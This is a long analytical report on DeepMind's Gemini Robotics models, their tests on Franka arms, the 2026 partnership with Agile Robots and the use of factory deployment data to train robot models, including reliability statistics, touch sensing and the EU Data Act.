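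A much simpler network that learned one task at a time did about as well as the Gemini model under these familiar conditions. The Gemini model did better when the researchers changed the lighting or background, moved the objects to new positions, or used objects of a different shape. These results give a factory that can keep everything constant little reason to prefer a general model.

Agile Robots bought Franka Emika, the maker of these arms, in 2023, so DeepMind was already testing on some of Agile Robots' hardware a year before the partnership. The later report identifies the arm as the Franka Research 3.

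This gave the two companies a head start, because DeepMind's engineers knew how to connect their model to a Franka arm and had recordings from it. DeepMind's use of the arm does not show that the companies were already working together on the experiments, since any laboratory can buy one. DeepMind thanks Apptronik for its support in both reports, but not Franka or Agile Robots. Neither report includes a test on Diana 7, the Thor arms or the Agile Hand.

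The on-device model did some of the same work in June. DeepMind had trained it only for ALOHA robots and then adapted it to a pair of Franka arms, which folded a dress and fitted industrial belts, according to The Robot Report.

### Version 1.5: a planner that calls on the movement model

DeepMind released version 1.5 on 25 September 2025 and described it in a second technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2025). In the first report, DeepMind had mostly tested the reasoning model and the VLA model separately. In the second, it combined them into one system, in which the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, plans and checks the work and uses the VLA model as a tool. The reasoning model can also talk to the user and look up information.

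The other change was written reasoning, which DeepMind calls "thinking". Before it moves, the VLA model can generate a few lines of text about what to do next, and these become part of its input. The text can name a step, such as picking up a water bottle, or a small motion, such as moving the gripper to the left. According to the report, this helps because it splits a hard problem into two easier ones. The model is already good at turning a picture and a long instruction into a short instruction, and it is easier to learn which movement matches "close the gripper" than "sort the clothes by colour".

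In DeepMind's tests on jobs with several steps, the model got further with written reasoning switched on. In one example, Apollo was packing a bag when a bottle slipped out of its right hand and landed near its left. The model then wrote an instruction to pick up the bottle with the left hand. A technician could use this text to find out what the robot was attempting when it failed, which is otherwise difficult with a neural network. DeepMind gives examples of this benefit but no measurements, so it is unclear how reliably the robot's movements follow the text.

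One of the test jobs for the Franka arms was to plug a power cable into a computer, plug in an orange network cable and take a pair of headphones off a hook. With the full system, the instruction would travel from the camera to the joints like this:

1. The reasoning model receives the request and a camera image. It divides the job into three steps and sends the first to the VLA model: connect the power plug to the computer.
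2. The VLA model receives that sentence with fresh images from the robot's cameras. It writes a line of reasoning, perhaps that the left gripper should move towards the plug.
3. From the images and the text, it calculates a chunk of movements, in the form of a list of numbers.
4. The arm's controller turns the numbers into commands for the motors in the joints. Franka's research interface works at 1,000 commands a second. If DeepMind used it at the first model's rate of 50 movements a second, software on the robot had to fill in about 20 commands for every movement.
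5. The cameras record the new position of the arm, and the VLA model repeats the process until the plug is in its socket.
6. The reasoning model checks the images. If the plug is in, it sends the instruction for the network cable. If the plug has fallen on the table, it sends the first instruction again or changes the plan.

The last check is harder than it seems because the scene may change before a model gives its judgement, and a single camera may miss a key detail, for instance when the arm hides the plug. DeepMind found that many models were too slow to be useful while a robot was moving, so it counted the delay when scoring them.

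DeepMind compared Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 with other models on 15 public tests of physical understanding. It scored 59.6 overall, ahead of Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro at 51.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 51.1. Its lead over GPT-5 came entirely from tests in which a model had to mark a place in an image, where it averaged 52.6 to GPT-5's 30.8. GPT-5 scored higher on questions about images and videos, 71.4 to 66.5. Pointing is the more useful skill for a robot that has to grasp something, but with a score of 52.6, the model still often marked the wrong place.

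### Motion transfer between robots

Researchers had to train the first Gemini Robotics model further for each new robot body, so a robot maker with several kinds of machine could not teach a skill once and use it on all of them. For version 1.5, they trained a single model on recordings from ALOHA, the Franka arms and Apollo. They also changed its architecture and training procedure so that it would learn what movements on different robots have in common. DeepMind calls this motion transfer. The report describes its effects in detail but gives few details of how it works.

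The researchers tested each robot on tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data. ALOHA received ten tasks from the Franka data, such as hanging tools on a vertical panel, although its own data came almost entirely from tabletop work. The Franka arms received 11 tasks from the other two robots, including opening drawers, and Apollo received seven from ALOHA. Models trained on data from a single robot did poorly on these tasks. The new model did much better and completed some of them.

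How much it helped depended on the robot:

- **ALOHA** already had a great deal of data. Adding recordings from other robots did little by itself, and the new training procedure accounted for most of the gain.
- **The Franka arms** had a moderate amount. They benefited from the extra recordings and again from the new procedure.
- **Apollo** had very little. It gained most from the extra recordings, but the new procedure added less, possibly because a humanoid differs so much from a pair of arms on a table.

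These results suggest that skills would carry over fairly well between a Franka arm and Agile Robots' Diana 7, which resembles it and accepts the same kinds of command. The company's humanoid, Agile ONE, is more comparable to Apollo. It would probably benefit from recordings made on arms but would also need many of its own, especially for its five-fingered hands. DeepMind published no test of either machine in 2025, so both expectations are extrapolated from other robots.

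### Version 1.5 on the Franka arms

The second report describes a far broader test of the Franka arms, with 44 tasks in three settings. At a workbench, the arms hung up tools and sorted gears into containers. At a computer, they inserted and removed cables. On the NIST board, they fitted and removed a timing belt, a round belt and a chain.

In the first two settings, the researchers also wrote some instructions in Spanish, put spelling mistakes in others, and varied the scene and the objects. Version 1.5 did clearly better than the on-device model under every kind of change. It had also learned from more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new design.

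The tests on the NIST board covered only conditions that matched the training data, so the evidence that the model could handle variations comes from the tests with tools and cables, not from the most demanding assembly work.

DeepMind mainly reported a progress score, which gives credit for a partly finished task. For the timing belt, a robot scored 0.1 for picking up the belt, 0.5 for getting it onto one wheel, 0.9 for both wheels and 1.0 once it had let go. This score helps researchers compare models that often fail. Success rates, which the report includes in an appendix, are a better guide for a production manager, because a belt on only one wheel is useless on a production line.

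During development, DeepMind did more than 90% of its test runs in a simulator. It checked that versions that performed better there also performed better on real robots, and it used real robots for its published comparisons.

The researchers tested the complete system on eight longer tasks, four of them on the Franka arms. Those four used household goods: the robot had to swap a tin of sardines with a bottle, clear a shelf, pick out the ingredients for a mushroom risotto, and remove the foods that a vegetarian with a nut allergy could not eat. DeepMind had trained the model further on the Franka arms to raise its success rate, so these results do not show how it would perform on a robot without that training.

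The complete system often reached a progress score of about 80%. The VLA model working alone reached 44% at best. The researchers also replaced the reasoning model with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary Gemini model, and sorted the failures over all eight tasks by cause:

| Cause of failure | With Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
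| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA model did not complete the movement | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

The better planner halved the failures, mostly by making fewer bad plans. Both systems used the same VLA model, but failed movements also became rarer with the better planner, perhaps because clearer instructions were easier to carry out. With that planner, movement caused as many failures as planning did.

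That balance would be different in a factory, where most jobs, such as filling trays with brackets, need little planning but require precise movements repeated thousands of times. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that the new model generalised better than its predecessor but was no more dexterous. DeepMind named reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves through trial and error, as one way to make later models more precise.

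Any developer could use the planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, through Google's public programming interface, but the VLA model, which moves the robot's arms, was available only to selected partners, as Parada (2025) explained in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*. A robot maker therefore needed an agreement with DeepMind to use the version 1.5 VLA model.

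## The March 2026 announcement: what was agreed and what was left open

Agile Robots had access to one of DeepMind's models for about a year before the two became partners. When DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics in March 2025, Parada named Agile Robots, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools as "trusted testers" of the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, but used the word "partnership" only for Apptronik. DeepMind wanted the testers' experience to guide the model's development.

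Testing the reasoning model was a modest form of cooperation. The model outputs only text, so Agile Robots still needed other software to move the arm. In June 2025 Graesser and Xia directed developers to examples from all four companies, without describing what Agile Robots had built. By July 2026 Google had more than 100 trusted testers, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, so most testers do not become partners. Two of the first four became partners within about a year, Boston Dynamics in January 2026 and Agile Robots in March.

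### The text of the announcement

Agile Robots published the announcement on 24 March 2026. It is short and general, and much of its meaning depends on how readers interpret a few phrases.

The companies call the arrangement a "strategic research partnership". The word "research" suggests that they are still finding out how well the models work on Agile Robots' machines, and it commits neither company to sell a product. "Strategic" adds little, since Apptronik and Boston Dynamics also used it for their agreements with DeepMind.

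The partners will combine the "Gemini Robotics foundation models" with Agile Robots' "scalable industrial robotics platform". The plural "models" presumably includes the VLA model, because any developer could already use the reasoning model without a partnership. "Platform" could mean a single arm or everything the company sells, including its AgileCore software. Elsewhere Agile Robots refers to its "hardware and other AI robotic solutions developed in Germany". If those solutions include its own AI models, DeepMind's would work alongside them, which would fit Chen's earlier insistence on training models in-house. "Developed in Germany" describes the engineering, but the company makes some of its machines in China.

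The companies plan to start with "high-value industrial use cases" in sectors that urgently need adaptable automation, and with tasks where "reliability and scale are critical". They do not name any specific tasks. Factories are an obvious choice for Agile Robots, which already has customers there, but factory work requires a level of reliability that DeepMind's models had not yet shown in tests on Franka arms.

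In the last and most specific part of the plan, the two teams will train, deploy and test robots jointly. Data from real operations will improve the models, which should then be good enough for more customers to use. The companies call this loop an "AI flywheel". "Jointly" could mean that Agile Robots' engineers adjust DeepMind's models themselves, or only that they supply recordings and try out each new version. The difference matters to Agile Robots because its engineers could fix a customer's problem without waiting for DeepMind if they could train the model themselves.

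Chen's statement emphasises the market, while Parada's emphasises AI development. Chen cites the company's 20,000 installations, predicts "autonomous, intelligent production systems that can transform entire industries", and says that integrating the models puts Agile Robots at the cutting edge of a fast-growing business. Parada talks about developing "more advanced AI models for the next generation of robots" and calls the partnership a step in bringing AI into the real world. She does not mention factories or any Agile Robots machine, whereas in January she had said that DeepMind wanted to explore what was possible with Boston Dynamics' "new Atlas robot". Agile Robots seems to want better products to sell, and DeepMind seems to want more robots and more situations to learn from. Those aims are compatible as long as customers buy the machines that interest researchers.

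Chen told Wessling and Demaitre that the work consists of a series of development and deployment phases, in which the teams repeatedly test and improve the robots, and that the companies expect to report important advances over time. Chen also said that they would use operational data "within the framework of agreed data governance and security standards". Some agreement on data apparently exists, but the companies have not published it.

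### What the companies left open

The announcement leaves out most of what a customer, an investor or a competitor would want to know:

- The companies give no price and do not say who pays. Agile Robots might pay for the models, DeepMind might pay for robots or data, or they might simply exchange the two.
- They give no end date and no milestones.
- They do not say whether the partnership is exclusive. In practice neither side has kept to one partner: DeepMind works with other robot makers, and Agile Robots also works with the chipmaker Nvidia.
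- They do not say how many robots will take part, at which sites or for which customers. The 20,000 installations are a count of past sales, and nothing suggests that all of them will run DeepMind's models.
- They do not match any model version to any machine. Version 1.5 was DeepMind's latest VLA model in March. Nor do they say whether the model will run in a data centre or on the robot.
- They do not say who owns the recordings, whether a factory can refuse to share them, or whether DeepMind may use them to train models for other robot makers.

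Such omissions are normal at this stage. The announcements by Apptronik and Boston Dynamics also lack prices and end dates. But without a target or a deadline, outsiders have no agreed measure of whether the partnership is succeeding, and they may be unable to tell a year of quiet progress from a year of failed experiments.

The data terms are probably the most important omission. A carmaker might accept a camera over a bin of brackets if the images stay in the building, but refuse if they could help train a robot for a rival's plant. Agile Robots has a similar conflict, since its recordings could improve a model that Boston Dynamics also uses. It needs either limits on their use or something valuable enough in return.

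Some press coverage went further than the companies did. Wessling and Demaitre's article was headlined "Agile Robots to deploy Google DeepMind foundation models on its humanoid", but neither the announcement nor Chen's comments in the article mention Agile ONE or any other humanoid. The partnership may well include Agile ONE eventually, but an arm would be easier to start with, because DeepMind had already adapted its models to Franka arms, while Agile Robots had presented its humanoid only four months earlier.

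### Apptronik and Boston Dynamics

DeepMind's two earlier partners both build humanoids. Apptronik (2024) said it aimed to build useful, general-purpose humanoids, while Boston Dynamics (2026) set out a narrower plan that starts with carmaking.

| | Apptronik | Boston Dynamics | Agile Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 19 December 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 24 March 2026 |
| Hardware | Apollo, a humanoid | Atlas, a humanoid | No machine named; the company sells arms, hands and mobile robots, and has a humanoid |
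| First tasks | Helping people "in dynamic environments" | Industrial tasks, starting with carmaking | Industrial and manufacturing tasks |
| First customer for the joint work | None named | Hyundai, the majority owner, plans to use Atlas in its plants | None named |
| DeepMind's public work on the partner's robots, to July 2026 | Tests on Apollo in 2025 and demonstrations on Apollo 2 in 2026 | A demonstration on the four-legged robot Spot | Tests on Franka arms in 2025 and a demonstration on a Franka pair in 2026 |

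Apptronik has the longest public record with DeepMind. It was much smaller than Agile Robots when it signed up, with 150 employees in December 2024, while Agile Robots reported more than 2,500 in March 2026. According to NASA, Apptronik had been bringing Apollo into Mercedes-Benz plants since March 2024, nine months before it announced the DeepMind partnership, so that work began without DeepMind's models.

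The Boston Dynamics agreement is the most concrete. In a separate release the same day, Boston Dynamics (2026) said it had committed all of its 2026 Atlas robots and would ship fleets to DeepMind and to Hyundai's robot training centre. Other customers would have to wait until early 2027. Engadget's *Boston Dynamics unveils production-ready version of Atlas robot at CES 2026* (2026) reports that Hyundai plans to use Atlas from 2028 for jobs such as parts sequencing (putting components in the order the assembly line needs them) and hopes to move on to assembling components in 2030. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) reports that Hyundai also aims to build 30,000 humanoids a year by 2028 and that its AI partners include Nvidia as well as DeepMind.

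These dates help in judging Agile Robots' announcement. Boston Dynamics' parent company, Hyundai, owns car plants and can wait, and it still allowed two years before the simpler job and four before assembly. Agile Robots has no such parent and must persuade independent manufacturers, who can compare a robot running a learned model with a programmed cell that already works.

Agile Robots has an advantage in its arms. Factories already know how to install, maintain and fence off robot arms, which can do useful work without having to walk or balance. For DeepMind, the partnership adds a supplier whose ordinary products are already in factories, and a way to learn about industrial work without waiting for humanoids to become reliable.

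### One model for many makers' robots

All three partnerships serve the same strategy. DeepMind, which does not sell robots, wants to supply what its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". The robot makers would build the bodies, and DeepMind would provide the models that plan the work and choose the movements.

The best argument for this is that robot data is scarce. Language models could be trained on vast amounts of text from the web, but somebody has to record every robot demonstration, and each maker has recordings mainly from its own machines. If recordings from one robot continue to help another, as they did with version 1.5, each new partner makes the model better for all the others. Agile ONE could benefit from recordings of Apollo and Atlas before it has many of its own.

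Sharing a model also spreads its cost. Google already develops Gemini for many other purposes, whereas Agile Robots' research budget has to cover arms, hands, a humanoid and software. Boston Dynamics has a far longer history in robotics, but it also decided to work with a partner. Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour for Atlas, said in the company's announcement that it knew it needed one to develop new kinds of VLA model for such complex robots.

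Adapting a shared model to a new robot may also be getting easier. In July 2026 DeepMind reported that its newest on-device model needed only a few hours, and typically fewer than 200 examples, to adapt to a new two-armed robot (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). A factory with machines from several makers could then use one planner to coordinate them.

Other companies build the robot and its model together. The trade publication R&D World reports that Tesla is developing its Optimus humanoid this way, using real-world data from its self-driving work. A company that controls both can redesign a finger if the robot keeps dropping screws, or add a sensor and start training with it the next week. It can also collect data from its own machines without negotiating with a supplier, and keep the improvements to itself. Chen made much the same argument before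 the partnership.

A robot maker that uses a shared model could lose the advantage of hardware such as force sensors. A model for every kind of robot will tend to rely on inputs that every robot has, mainly camera images. If the model doesn't use the Diana 7 arm's torque sensors, a cheaper arm with the same camera might do the job nearly as well. An in-house model could use the torque measurements from the start.

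Agile Robots also faces a commercial risk. If competitors can use the same DeepMind models, it has to compete on its hardware, integration work and customer relationships. Google is also moving closer to Agile Robots' market. Wessling and Demaitre report that Intrinsic, which makes software for industrial robots, recently joined Google as a distinct group and will work closely with DeepMind. Intrinsic's software could compete with AgileCore.

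DeepMind also depends on its partners. The Next Web points out that Google makes the software but not the robots, and that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds. It reasonably counts Agile Robots, which is based in Munich, among Google's Western partners. But Agile Robots also has factories in China, so under a ban, where it builds a robot could affect whether it can sell that robot in the United States.

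The evidence for a shared model is stronger for planning than for fine movement. A plan to fill a tray, check it and set aside bent brackets is much the same whichever robot carries it out. Seating a cylinder head or turning a small screw depends on the particular hand and the forces it can measure. Agile Robots could therefore use DeepMind's models for the top two of Chen's three layers and keep the lowest in-house, which the announcement doesn't rule out. Building everything in-house could still plausibly produce better factory robots, but Tesla's choice to do so isn't evidence that it does.

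### Signs of joint work since March

The clearest public sign of a closer relationship came on 30 July 2026, when DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2. At the end of the announcement, Parada thanked "our partners: Apptronik, Boston Dynamics, and Agile Robots teams for their support". DeepMind had not thanked Agile Robots in its 2025 technical reports. It is unclear from this acknowledgement whether Agile Robots provided robots, recordings, engineers or advice.

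In July, DeepMind used a Franka Duo, a two-armed system with simple grippers, for delicate work such as packing objects tightly. It had used Franka arms before the partnership, so it might have chosen the Duo anyway. For work with five-fingered hands, it put a SharpaWave hand on Apptronik's Apollo 2. It used Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen robots to show that its on-device model could adapt to unfamiliar machines. Parada does not mention Diana 7, the Thor arms, the Agile Hand or Agile ONE.

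Boston Dynamics received more visible attention. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* includes a demonstration in which the reasoning model directs Spot to fetch a snack, and other developers can use the code. Spot already has its own commands for walking and gripping, so the reasoning model could control it without a VLA model. Agile Robots could publish a similar demonstration with an arm and AgileCore as a quick way to show its technology working with Google DeepMind's.

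DeepMind has continued to update the models, and released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as DeepMind's most capable VLA model, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety. Agile Robots therefore has to integrate a model that has changed twice since March. Each new version may handle more tasks, but a factory would need to test it again before trusting it with work the previous version already did well.

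## Using data from working robots to train the models

Agile Robots and DeepMind plan a data loop that starts with deployment data, which robots record while doing real work for a customer rather than in a laboratory or training centre. Researchers have shown that parts of this loop work. In a factory, much also depends on what the robots record and whether the customer lets the recordings leave the building.

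### From a dropped bracket to a better model

Suppose a learned model is running the bracket cell described earlier, and the gripper drops a bracket on the edge of the tray. Developers can learn from the mistake only if the robot recorded what led up to it. A full record of one attempt, which engineers call an episode, includes:

- the images from the cameras above the bin and on the wrist
- the positions of the joints and gripper, and the movements that the model commanded
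- the loads on the joints or hand, if the arm can measure them
- the instruction, and the version of the model that was running
- the outcome, and any moment when a person stepped in

All of these data need timestamps from a common clock. If the images lag a tenth of a second behind the joint positions, a gripper moving at half a metre a second will appear five centimetres from its actual position. A model trained on many such recordings may learn to miss the objects it reaches for.

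Storing the data is manageable, but deciding which episodes to keep is harder. Two compressed video streams of 5 megabits a second each produce about 4.5 gigabytes an hour. Position, speed and torque readings from seven joints, taken 1,000 times a second, add only about 0.3 gigabytes. A sensible rule would be to keep every failure and intervention, any episode with an unfamiliar-looking scene, and a small sample of ordinary successes. Without that sample, the model might become worse at picking up brackets even as it improved at recovering dropped ones.

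Each episode also needs a label of success or failure. Sometimes sensors can provide it. The welder may have one that detects a backward bracket, and torque sensors in an arm can detect whether a part went in with the usual force. Otherwise, a technician can press a button, or an embodied reasoning model can classify the final image.

Automatic judging becomes less practical once the robot rarely fails. If the robot succeeds in 9,900 of 10,000 attempts and the judging model is right 95% of the time, the model will flag 95 of the 100 failures, but also 495 successes. Only about one in six flagged attempts is a real failure, and a person may have to watch all 590 to find the 95 failures.

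The simplest way to use the labelled episodes is to discard the failures and train the model to imitate the successes. This is fairly safe, but the model learns nothing from the dropped bracket. Human corrections, which the DAgger method uses, are more informative if a technician makes them by teleoperation. In a busy factory, though, the technician will often reach in and move the bracket by hand, which gives the model no robot movement to imitate.

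Failures can also help directly if developers can work out which movements caused them. The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence tested a way to do this in its November 2025 paper *A VLA That Learns From Experience*. Its robots first learned from demonstrations to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso on a professional machine. They then practised on their own, with people sometimes taking over to correct them. The researchers used the outcome of each attempt to train a second network, called a value function, which estimates how far the robot is from finishing. Each step subtracts one point from the attempt's score, and failure subtracts many more.

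A movement's score, or advantage, compares the estimates before and after it:

advantage = points gained or lost during the movement + value afterwards − value before

If the network estimates that the robot needs 60 more steps to place a bracket, the value is −60. Suppose the robot spends ten steps on a good grasp and then needs 40 more. The advantage is −10 − 40 + 60 = +10. If it spends the ten steps knocking the bracket into a corner and then needs 70 more, the advantage is −10 − 70 + 60 = −20. The researchers labelled movements as good or bad by their advantage, and counted all human corrections as good. They trained the VLA model on all the data, including the labels, and then had it produce only movements like those labelled good.

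On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The box-folding robot made boxes used for packaging in a factory.

This is good evidence that a robot can get better at a job by doing it, but weaker evidence for the loop that Agile Robots and DeepMind describe, because one company controlled the robots, the recordings and the labels, and the robots practiced on chosen jobs. Halving the failure rate may also not be enough. If it fell from 10% to 5%, a robot that handles a bracket every ten seconds would still fail 18 times an hour.

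### Testing the new version

Before a retrained model goes back to the line, engineers need to know whether it has improved or become worse at anything. They can start by running it on stored episodes and comparing its movements with the recorded ones. This catches gross errors, but it can't reliably measure success because two different movements can both place a bracket correctly. A simulator is a better filter, and DeepMind already does most of its development tests in one. The model can also run in "shadow mode" on the real line, where it receives live images and calculates movements while the old version still controls the arm.

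After that, the new version needs testing on real robots, ideally in a spare cell with a fixed set of awkward brackets, then on one production arm, with the old version ready to take over. Higher reliability targets require many more attempts. If the robot completes 300 attempts without a failure, engineers can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 1%. To be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which takes more than eight hours at ten seconds each. Reliably detecting an improvement in the success rate from 99% to 99.5% takes roughly 4,700 attempts with each version.

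A large fleet can make that comparison quickly. One hundred arms doing the same job could finish both halves in about 16 minutes. Repetition is a weakness in training data, but it is useful for measuring reliability. However, changing the model can reopen questions about machine safety, so a factory may not want a new version every week.

### What 1,600 robot-hours contain

The same hundred arms, working two eight-hour shifts, would log 1,600 robot-hours a day. At ten seconds per bracket, they would make 576,000 attempts a day. In two days they would produce more episodes than the Open X-Embodiment collection contains.

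But if the arms run a taught program, the episodes are nearly identical, and the log may contain only joint positions, cycle times and error codes. Engineers can use such logs to predict when a gearbox will wear out, but not to teach a VLA model to find a bracket in a bin.

The useful part of the total could be much smaller. The shares in this table are invented, because Agile Robots has not published real ones:

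| Arms counted | Number of arms | Robot-hours a day | Attempts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arms | 100 | 1,600 | 576,000 |
| Arms whose work varies | 20 | 320 | 115,200 |
| Of these, arms with suitable cameras recording | 10 | 160 | 57,600 |
| Of these, arms whose owner lets the recordings leave | 5 | 80 | 28,800 |

At a 99% success rate, the last row would still include 288 failures a day, which is plenty to learn from. But the data would come from only five workstations, and a model learns more from a variety of places and objects than from repetition in one place.

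In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 robot trials. They separately varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations, then tested the robot in new places with new objects. Success rose steadily with more places and objects, but extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. For tasks such as pouring water, they recommended about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each. With that data, about 1,600 demonstrations in all, the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in new surroundings.

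Lin and colleagues trained a small network for each task, so their numbers may not apply to a large VLA model already trained on broad data. The general pattern seems to hold in later work. Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues used 2,535 demonstrations of one packaging job at Siemens and did not get the reliability they wanted. According to The Robot Report, the Shanghai company AgiBot built its 2026 data set from free-form recordings in shops, homes and other everyday places instead of repeating scripted demonstrations.

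More recordings do help if they are varied. In November 2025 the American start-up Generalist AI reported training a model called GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces. Its models improved predictably as the training data grew, and it was adding 10,000 hours a week. The hundred arms would record nearly as much, 8,000 hours in a five-day week, but from at most a hundred workstations.

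The customer and DeepMind may therefore want different recordings. A factory with one difficult bracket mainly needs more recordings of that bracket, and Kim and colleagues' controllers at Neuromeka learned a narrow job from a few minutes of data. DeepMind wants a model that works in factories it wasn't trained on, so data from a new plant is probably more useful to DeepMind than more data from a plant where robots have already been recorded for months.

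Real workplaces add conditions that a laboratory leaves out. *EXPLAINED* (2025), from another robot maker, Agility Robotics, argues that a customer's site may be dustier, brighter or darker than any copy of it, and that nobody knows in advance how it will differ. Training centres try to add some of this variety deliberately, but they can include only the problems their staff think of. At one centre in China, instructors change the lighting, put obstacles in front of a cup and keep recordings of the robot dropping it, according to China Daily's *Do androids dream of domestic feats?*

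### How Agile Robots gathers data now

Most of the data collection that Agile Robots has publicly described is deliberate teaching. After visiting the company's headquarters, its factory in Fürstenfeldbruck near Munich and its Robot Academy, a training facility for robots, Manuel Christa called training data the company's main bottleneck, ahead of the AI models themselves (*Wo hierzulande Roboter Roboter bauen*, 2026). Ciupek reported in October 2026 that Franka arms in Munich collect data for AI models.

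Agile Robots' job advertisement for a *Robot Teleoperator* in Munich describes the daily work. The operator steers robot arms through picking, sorting and simple assembly, following set procedures. They also record, label and check the data, and report anything odd. The company wants the demonstrations to be "consistent and realistic". These aims can conflict, because models learn easily from very consistent demonstrations, but the brackets in a real bin vary in how they lie.

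Agile Robots also checks whether the recordings are useful. The job described in its *Working Student (m/f/d) Robot Teaching Solutions & Learning Signal Evaluation* listing includes training VLA models further on different sets of demonstrations and comparing the results. This is a good way to find out early if a set of recordings has taught the robot very little.

A second source of data is Agile Robots' own manufacturing. Before the partnership, the company said it trained its own foundation model partly on real data from this work. It makes nearly all its products in-house, so it can record the assembly of a robot joint without asking a customer. The company described these recordings as a competitive advantage over rivals that use only synthetic or generic data.

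Evidence from customers' factories is thinner. The clearest example is an undated advertisement, Agile Robots' *Intern (m/f/d) Robot Teaching & VLA Data Engineering*. The intern teaches an industrial "semi-humanoid" robot at a customer's production site to pick up workpieces and put them into a fixture, much like the bracket job. The recordings train VLA models. The intern may use several tools:

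- a Universal Manipulation Interface, a gripper with a camera that a person holds and moves without a robot
- a GELLO device, a small copy of the robot arm whose joints a person bends while the real arm follows
- a space mouse, a knob that moves the gripper when a person pushes or twists it
- ordinary robot programming

So Agile Robots intends to collect training data inside a customer's plant. But the data would come from a person teaching a robot before it can do the job, not yet from a working robot's own successes and failures. The advertisement mentions neither DeepMind nor Gemini, and the models could be Agile Robots' own.

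Automation World's *Google DeepMind and Agile Robotics Combine Robotics Platforms* (2026) reports that data from real operations will improve "Google DeepMind's models". That is the natural reading of the companies' plan, but Agile Robots could also use the same recordings for its own model. Neither company has shown that a Gemini model improved after training on data from an Agile Robots customer.

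### Whether cameras are enough

Even a large and varied data set may lack information about touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that companies are trying to teach robots hand skills from videos and teleoperation that contain almost no such information. Brooks co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot and is a former head of MIT's AI laboratory.

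Brooks begins with human hands, which have about 17,000 touch receptors. He describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took roughly four times as long to pick up and light a match, although they could still see and move normally. He also argues that neural networks for speech and images succeeded partly because engineers had spent decades learning how to capture and prepare sound and pictures, whereas engineers have no comparable experience with touch. If Brooks is right, millions more hours of video will not give a robot human-like dexterity, because video doesn't record what the hand feels.

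Teleoperation provides the best evidence that camera images can be enough for tasks involving touch. If a person can close the zip on a lunch box while steering a robot through cameras, without any sense of touch, the images must contain enough information for that job. DeepMind's model learned to pack a lunch box from such demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's espresso robot also worked from camera images and joint positions. Cameras often show the effects of force, such as a bag stretching or a bracket tilting against its slot.

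This reply covers only the jobs that people can do without touch. If operators keep failing at a task because they can't feel the part, the task may never enter the training data, which will then make cameras look more adequate than they are. Brooks's claim is also about the full dexterity of human hands, which most factory jobs do not need. A two-finger gripper can fill a tray with brackets, but pushing a plug into a car's wiring, out of the camera's sight, is closer to the work Brooks had in mind.

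Adding force measurements seems to help with that kind of work. In *ForceVLA* (2025), Jiawen Yu and colleagues gave a VLA model readings of the forces at the robot's hand and tested it on five jobs that involve contact, including inserting a plug and peeling a cucumber. Its average success rate was about 23 percentage points higher than that of similar models without this design, and it reached 80% on the plug. These were small laboratory tests, but they suggest that force-sensing arms could be useful for more than stopping safely.

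The torque sensors in Diana 7's joints could register that a bracket has caught on its slot before the camera shows it. But they measure the overall load on the arm and are poor at detecting a small screw starting to slip between two fingers. Detecting that slip requires fingertip sensors, which Agile Robots has built into Agile ONE's hands.

The person recording a demonstration may also need to feel the contact. An operator who cannot feel resistance tends to push too hard or move very cautiously, and the model then imitates that. Agile Robots appears to be working on this, since it has advertised for a *(Senior) Robotics Engineer* to assess force feedback and other touch signals in robot teaching. The choice of recording tool also limits what a model can learn from the demonstrations. A Universal Manipulation Interface, in its basic form, records video and hand movement but no contact forces.

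Storing force readings now would make sense for Agile Robots, even if DeepMind's current model cannot use them. The readings take up little space, and a future model might accept them. They can also improve a model that takes only images as input. For example, if the torque record shows that a plug clicked into place, software can label the episode a success without human review.

### Who may use the recordings

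The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers data from connected products, including industrial machines. A company that holds such data, as Agile Robots would if recordings reached its servers, may use the non-personal part only under a contract with the user, which is normally the factory that owns or leases the robot.

The Act also bars the data holder from passing the non-personal product data to another company except to fulfil its contract with the user. Agile Robots can therefore send a customer's recordings to DeepMind only if its contract with that customer provides for this. The data holder may not use the data to work out the customer's production methods in a way that could harm the customer's market position.

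Under the EU's Data Act, the factory can request the data and have it sent to another company, such as one that repairs robots. But the Act bars the largest digital platforms, which EU law calls gatekeepers, from receiving data through this right, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is one of them. The partnership is still possible, but Google has to obtain the data through voluntary contracts.

The Act is not meant to cover films and similar content that a user records. A lawyer could argue about whether a robot's camera images count, though images taken to find a bracket seem closer to sensor readings. The Act also generally excludes information that a company derives from the data through substantial further work, so a factory could probably demand a copy of its recordings but not of the model trained on them.

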